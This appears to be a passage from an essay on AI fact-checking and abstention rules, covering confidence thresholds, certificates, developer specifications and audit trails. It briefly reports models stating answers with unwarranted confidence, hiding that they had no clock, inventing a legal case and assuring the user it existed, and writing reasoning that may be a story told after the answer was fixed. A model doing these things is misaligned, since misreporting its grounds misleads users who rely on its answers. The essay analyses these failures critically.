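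The figure of 97 per cent assumes that the source can supply the right answer if the recalled one is wrong, but some sources can only confirm an answer or fail to confirm it. Suppose an independent page confirms true claims 95 per cent of the time and false ones 20 per cent of the time. It will confirm the assistant's answer in 80 per cent of cases, raising the assistant's confidence to 95 per cent, and in the rest the assistant should abstain. The expected score from checking is then 0.54 points after the deduction for checking, still much better than the 0.2 expected without it. But if the page shares an origin with the assistant's answer and confirms false claims 80 per cent of the time, the expected score from checking is only 0.18, slightly worse than not checking.

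Checking can also be wasteful when recall is excellent. At a threshold of 50 per cent, an assistant that is 99 per cent sure that *The Third Man* came out in 1949 scores 0.98 by stating that date. If it first consulted a source that left it 97 per cent confident, it would score 0.84.

For a child's medicine, a wrong dose might be 99 times as bad as a right one is good, which sets the threshold at 99 per cent. An assistant that is 97 per cent confident would lose 2 points on average by stating the dose, so it needs a better source, such as the manufacturer's leaflet, or it should give no figure. This puts a number on the idea that a speaker should check when an error would be serious. It doesn't capture Palmira's view that a sign of error can create a duty to check even when the stakes are trivial, except where the sign lowers the assistant's confidence.

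An assistant with a search tool still needs such a rule. Kalai and colleagues note that grading answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing when the search fails to find a good answer.

### Confident wording

An assistant can keep to its threshold and still mislead people by the way it words its answers. *The Polite Liar* gives the example of a model that reports 70 per cent confidence in its answers to fifty trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so a user who believes them all will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. The paper proposes matching the wording to the confidence, so that the model states an answer flatly above 90 per cent, qualifies it between 60 and 80 per cent, and leads with its uncertainty below 60 per cent.

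The paper traces the flat wording to training on human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers and tend to prefer the fuller and more polished one. They mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so training makes confident answers more common whether or not the model has grounds for them. Because this kind of training never takes truth into account, the result resembles what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This differs from lying, since a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

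The paper cites as evidence a 2023 study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over doctors' answers, though the study did not separately assess the answers' accuracy. The paper also quotes a model that gave the exact time in Tokyo and did not disclose that it had no access to a clock until the user objected.

Raters' preferences carry some information about truth, even though raters who can't check an answer have little to go on except how it reads. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on ratings reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Current models also differ greatly in how often they guess, which suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce guessing. Kalai and colleagues put more of the blame on tests than on raters. If they are right, companies should change how tests are scored, but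 if raters are responsible, companies should train them to penalise unsupported claims, as *The Polite Liar* recommends. Companies could do both, though their products would seem somewhat less helpful. The paper cites Evans and colleagues for the finding that rewarding "I don't know" makes models more truthful but less helpful in users' eyes.

### No verdict without a certificate

A statement can meet any probability threshold short of certainty without evidence about the particular case. For example, the odds alone can make it very likely that a lottery ticket has lost. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes a rule under which high probability is never enough by itself. In high-stakes domains, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". A domain is high-stakes if the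 system's outputs can affect health, liberty, legal status, public debate or similar basic interests.

This rule is modelled on the work of L. E. J. Brouwer, a Dutch mathematician who held that a mathematical statement is true only once someone has proved it. Most mathematicians would say that the digit 7 either appears infinitely often in the decimal expansion of π or does not. Brouwer refused to assert even this while nobody had a way to find out which. Jülich doesn't apply Brouwer's account of truth to ordinary facts. It can be true that a minister took bribes before anyone can show it, but the system may not say so until it has a certificate.

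A certificate sets out the claim, the evidence or calculation that supports it, the assumptions, the range of cases it covers, the date and the sources. It must pass a checking procedure that the system's operator doesn't control alone. The clearest existing example comes from mathematics, where proof-checking programs such as Lean accept a step only if it follows from what came before, so readers don't have to trust whatever wrote the proof.

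For less clear-cut questions, Jülich imagines a chatbot that estimates how strongly the public record supports a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes a range guaranteed to contain the true score. An institution outside the system sets the level of support needed for an assertion, in this example 0.7. The system returns "Asserted" if the whole range is at or above 0.7, "Denied" if the whole range is below it, and "Undetermined" if only part of the range is below it.

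In the worked example, newspapers report that an energy minister leased oil reserves cheaply to companies that gave him loans and gifts. The chatbot's range is 0.42 to 0.81, so it returns "Undetermined". An ordinary system with a single score of 0.73 might have said that he was probably corrupt. After a congressional committee publishes documents and sworn testimony against him, the range narrows to 0.76 to 0.84, and the chatbot may assert the allegation with the certificate attached. If the inquiry had cleared him, the range might have been 0.12 to 0.29 and the status "Denied".

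"Denied" is the weakest part of this scheme. If the range were 0.60 to 0.65, the evidence would on balance support the allegation, but the rule would return "Denied" because the whole range is below 0.7. Jülich explains that the statuses describe what the system is entitled to say, not whether the minister is guilty, so "Denied" strictly means only that the evidence falls short of the standard. Many users would take it to mean that he is innocent. It would be safer to require a separate certificate for the claim that he did nothing wrong, and to return "Undetermined" when neither that claim nor the allegation has one.

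### Why yes and no are not enough

Jülich supports the third status with what the paper calls a design lemma. Suppose a system answers yes or no to every question in some range, and each answer comes with a certificate that passes a sound check. Anyone could then settle any question in that range by running the system and checking the certificate. So if some questions in the range can't be settled with the available evidence and computing time, the system must either leave them undetermined or give some answers without a valid certificate.

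The proof takes only a few lines, and Jülich describes it as deliberately elementary. It shows that a company can't promise both a verdict on every question and a certificate for every verdict unless it accepts only questions it can settle. A company could keep both promises if its assistant answered only questions about the opening dates in an official register of bridges, but not if the assistant also took questions about who ordered the steel. The proof does not show that certificates are worth having.

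This lets companies cheat by declaring hard questions out of range to reduce the number of undetermined answers, or by allowing too little computing time to settle awkward ones. Jülich therefore wants outside auditors to be able to inspect these settings and any changes to them. Each undetermined answer must also come with a reason. The public evidence may be insufficient, the sources or the scope of the question may be impossible to verify, the computed range may not settle the matter, or the system may have run out of time. Knowing the reason helps a user decide what to do next, since they might wait for an inquiry if the evidence is insufficient but try again if the system ran out of time.

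### The cost in unanswered questions

The obvious objection is that such a system would rarely answer, because guaranteed ranges tend to widen as a calculation passes through the many layers of a large model, until they are too wide to support a verdict. Jülich accepts that strict guarantees are an ideal for now, and suggests leaving the language model unchanged and adding a separate program to select which of its claims may be issued as verdicts. This makes the rule more practical, but the guarantee is then only as good as the method that turns documents into a score. In the example of the minister, building a meaningful score for corruption would be much harder than comparing it with 0.7.

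The paper doesn't measure how many right answers the rule would block. Suppose, hypothetically, that an assistant would get 95 of a hundred medical questions right and 5 wrong, and that certificates are available for 60 of its right answers and none of its wrong ones. The rule then prevents 5 errors but also blocks 35 right answers. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 87.5 per cent. Questions about a child's dose probably meet this condition, but most people's questions about vitamins probably don't.

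Jülich replies that the rule is meant only for high-stakes domains, where unwarranted confidence often does more harm than restraint. Jülich adds that the system may still describe the public record when it can't give a verdict. This second reply considerably reduces the rule's drawbacks. An assistant that may not state the right dose on its own authority could still report the dose given in the manufacturer's leaflet, just as it can report a ministry's death toll without vouching for it.

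Other drawbacks are harder to avoid. Users who keep getting "Undetermined" may move to a chatbot that answers everything, which would leave them less protected than before. People who are poorly represented in the data may also get more than their share of undetermined answers, and so face delays or extra scrutiny. Jülich recommends tracking the rate of undetermined answers for different groups and guaranteeing a prompt route to human review. These measures would help with a benefits claim, which an official has to decide eventually, but would do little for someone asking a chatbot about a medicine late at night.

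### The developers' own rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public statement of how its models should behave. It contains some hard rules that nobody can override and many defaults that developers or users can, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override, whereas a model may adjust its tone to suit the conversation. The February 2025 version ranked its instruction to express uncertainty below its rules against lying and factual errors, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. *The Polite Liar* gives a reason to worry about this ranking, because a true answer stated without qualification breaks neither of the higher rules even if the model was only 70 per cent confident of it.

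The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) allows a model to depart from the truth only as a last resort, either to protect information that its instructions mark as confidential or when a user is clearly trying to trick it into revealing those instructions. If a user asks whether the instructions contain a certain word and the answer is confidential, the model should decline to answer rather than say "no". This rule is important for trust, but it does little to prevent false birthdays, since a model can get a birthday wrong without trying to deceive.

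The same version gives more relevant guidance on medical, legal and financial questions. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. Answering "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rules. An acceptable answer explains that a drop in blood pressure typically causes this kind of dizziness, lists some other causes, and advises seeing a doctor if it happens often. In another example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, and a reply that offers little beyond a refusal to advise also breaks the rules. OpenAI therefore rejects unsupported verdicts, as Jülich does, but also rejects abstentions that give the user no useful information.

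OpenAI leaves much of the checking on these subjects to the user. It points to ChatGPT's general notice about checking important facts and adds that users should not rely on the model's response alone. Like the warnings Riehl saw, this notice can't identify which answers need checking. The guidance also requires a disclaimer about the particular answer, which is more useful provided the model doesn't attach one to every medical answer, however well supported.

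According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified what models should do about false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The change addresses a weakness that Suzgun and colleagues had found six months earlier. Chatbots with excellent scores on ordinary news questions did far worse when a question assumed something false.

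Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it has written for its Claude models. It says the document explains the values it would like Claude to have and the reasons for them, and offers advice on difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. How an assistant handles that trade-off affects whether people are warranted in believing it, as well as how kind it is. The father who would have told his sick mother that her grandson was well, whatever the truth, gave her no knowledge even though the boy was well. If an assistant softened bad news in the same way, its good news would be worthless as evidence. The reasons in the constitution may help a model in unforeseen situations, but an outsider will find it harder to tell whether an answer violates the constitution than to apply one of OpenAI's worked examples.

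### Whether models follow them

OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the text or accidentally instill behavior that conflicts with it. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave badly elsewhere. Some of the mismatch is deliberate, because OpenAI aims to write the document up to three months ahead of what its models do.

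To measure the gap, OpenAI has published test scenarios that cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. It reports that newer models do broadly better than older ones, and acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by rules written after their release. A few examples per rule can show that a model generally follows the rule, but they can't measure how often it gives a false date to the millions of people who use it.

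Results from outside tests are less favorable. When GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 failed to give a right answer on Artificial Analysis's recall test, they gave a wrong one at least half the time. This shows that both models often guess, but not that they broke their developers' rules. To show that, a tester would need to know how confident the developer wants a model to be before it answers. A stated threshold of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose would provide this information.

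### An audit trail

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, call for a "justificatory audit trail" that a user could request for any claim an assistant makes. It would explain how the assistant reached its conclusion, which tools it used, how it vetted its sources, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would make the conclusion false. They compare it to the methods section of a scientific paper.

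Unlike a citation, which only identifies a page, the trail also shows why the assistant preferred it. For the date of *The Third Man*, the trail might record that two sources gave 1949 and one gave 1950, and that the later date was for the American release. A user whose DVD case is dated 1950 could then see that the discrepancy was not a mistake.

It is difficult to get a true account of how an assistant reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that models' written reasoning can be a plausible explanation for an answer that was already fixed. If a model recalled a date and then wrote a convincing story about weighing three sources, it would mislead its user much as ChatGPT misled Schwartz when it assured him that the case it had invented was in the legal databases. An audit trail is therefore more trustworthy when a separate program records the searches as they happen. Marchal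 and colleagues propose such records for exchanges between AI systems, in a standard form that nobody can alter afterwards. But a log showing that the assistant opened a page doesn't show that the page influenced its answer.

They also propose cryptographically signed records that follow a piece of content from one author or program to the next. In the case of the councillor's birthday, an assistant could discount the profile as a second source if the profile's record showed that a model had written it without looking up the date. This would work even if the record began with the profile and so didn't show that the model had learned the date from the newspaper's mistake. But the proposal would reduce privacy, since records of who wrote what could also serve surveillance.

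### Triggers, auditors and fallbacks

The proposals differ in what prompts a check, who can tell whether an assistant has followed the rule, and what happens when no check is possible.

| Rule | What triggers a check | Who can verify compliance | If no check is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold, with a price on lookups | An expected gain greater than the cost of looking | Anyone with test questions and the right answers | State the answer if confidence is above the threshold; otherwise say "I don't know" |
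| Certificate rule | Any verdict in a high-stakes domain | An auditor, for each verdict | Return "Undetermined" with a reason |
| OpenAI's guidance on medical, legal and financial questions | The subject, though the user does much of the checking | Mainly OpenAI; outsiders can compare answers with the published examples | Give information with a disclaimer and suggest a professional where appropriate |
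| Audit trail | A user's request, or a conflict between sources | Whoever can read the trail and its logs | Warn the user about gaps in the record, or refuse |

Testers can verify the threshold rule only over many answers. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time when it claims to be right, it has followed the rule, and a user has good grounds for trusting it on similar questions. But she can't tell from this record whether a particular answer is among the 3 per cent that are wrong. A certificate or an audit trail covers that particular answer, but she needs the time and skill to read it, or someone she trusts to read it for her. Few people even click on a link, so auditors would have to do most of the reading.

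The fallbacks matter most to someone like the father who asks about his daughter's medicine when the assistant can't search. Suppose it recalls the right dose with 97 per cent confidence. Under a 99 per cent threshold, it should say that it doesn't know, which protects the child but doesn't help her father. Under the certificate rule, it would add that it has no source it can verify. OpenAI's guidance would have it give general information and suggest asking a professional, but doesn't make clear whether that information may include the recalled dose. The assistant would do best to combine parts of all three by giving no figure, explaining that it couldn't look one up, and telling him to read the leaflet in the box or ring a pharmacist.
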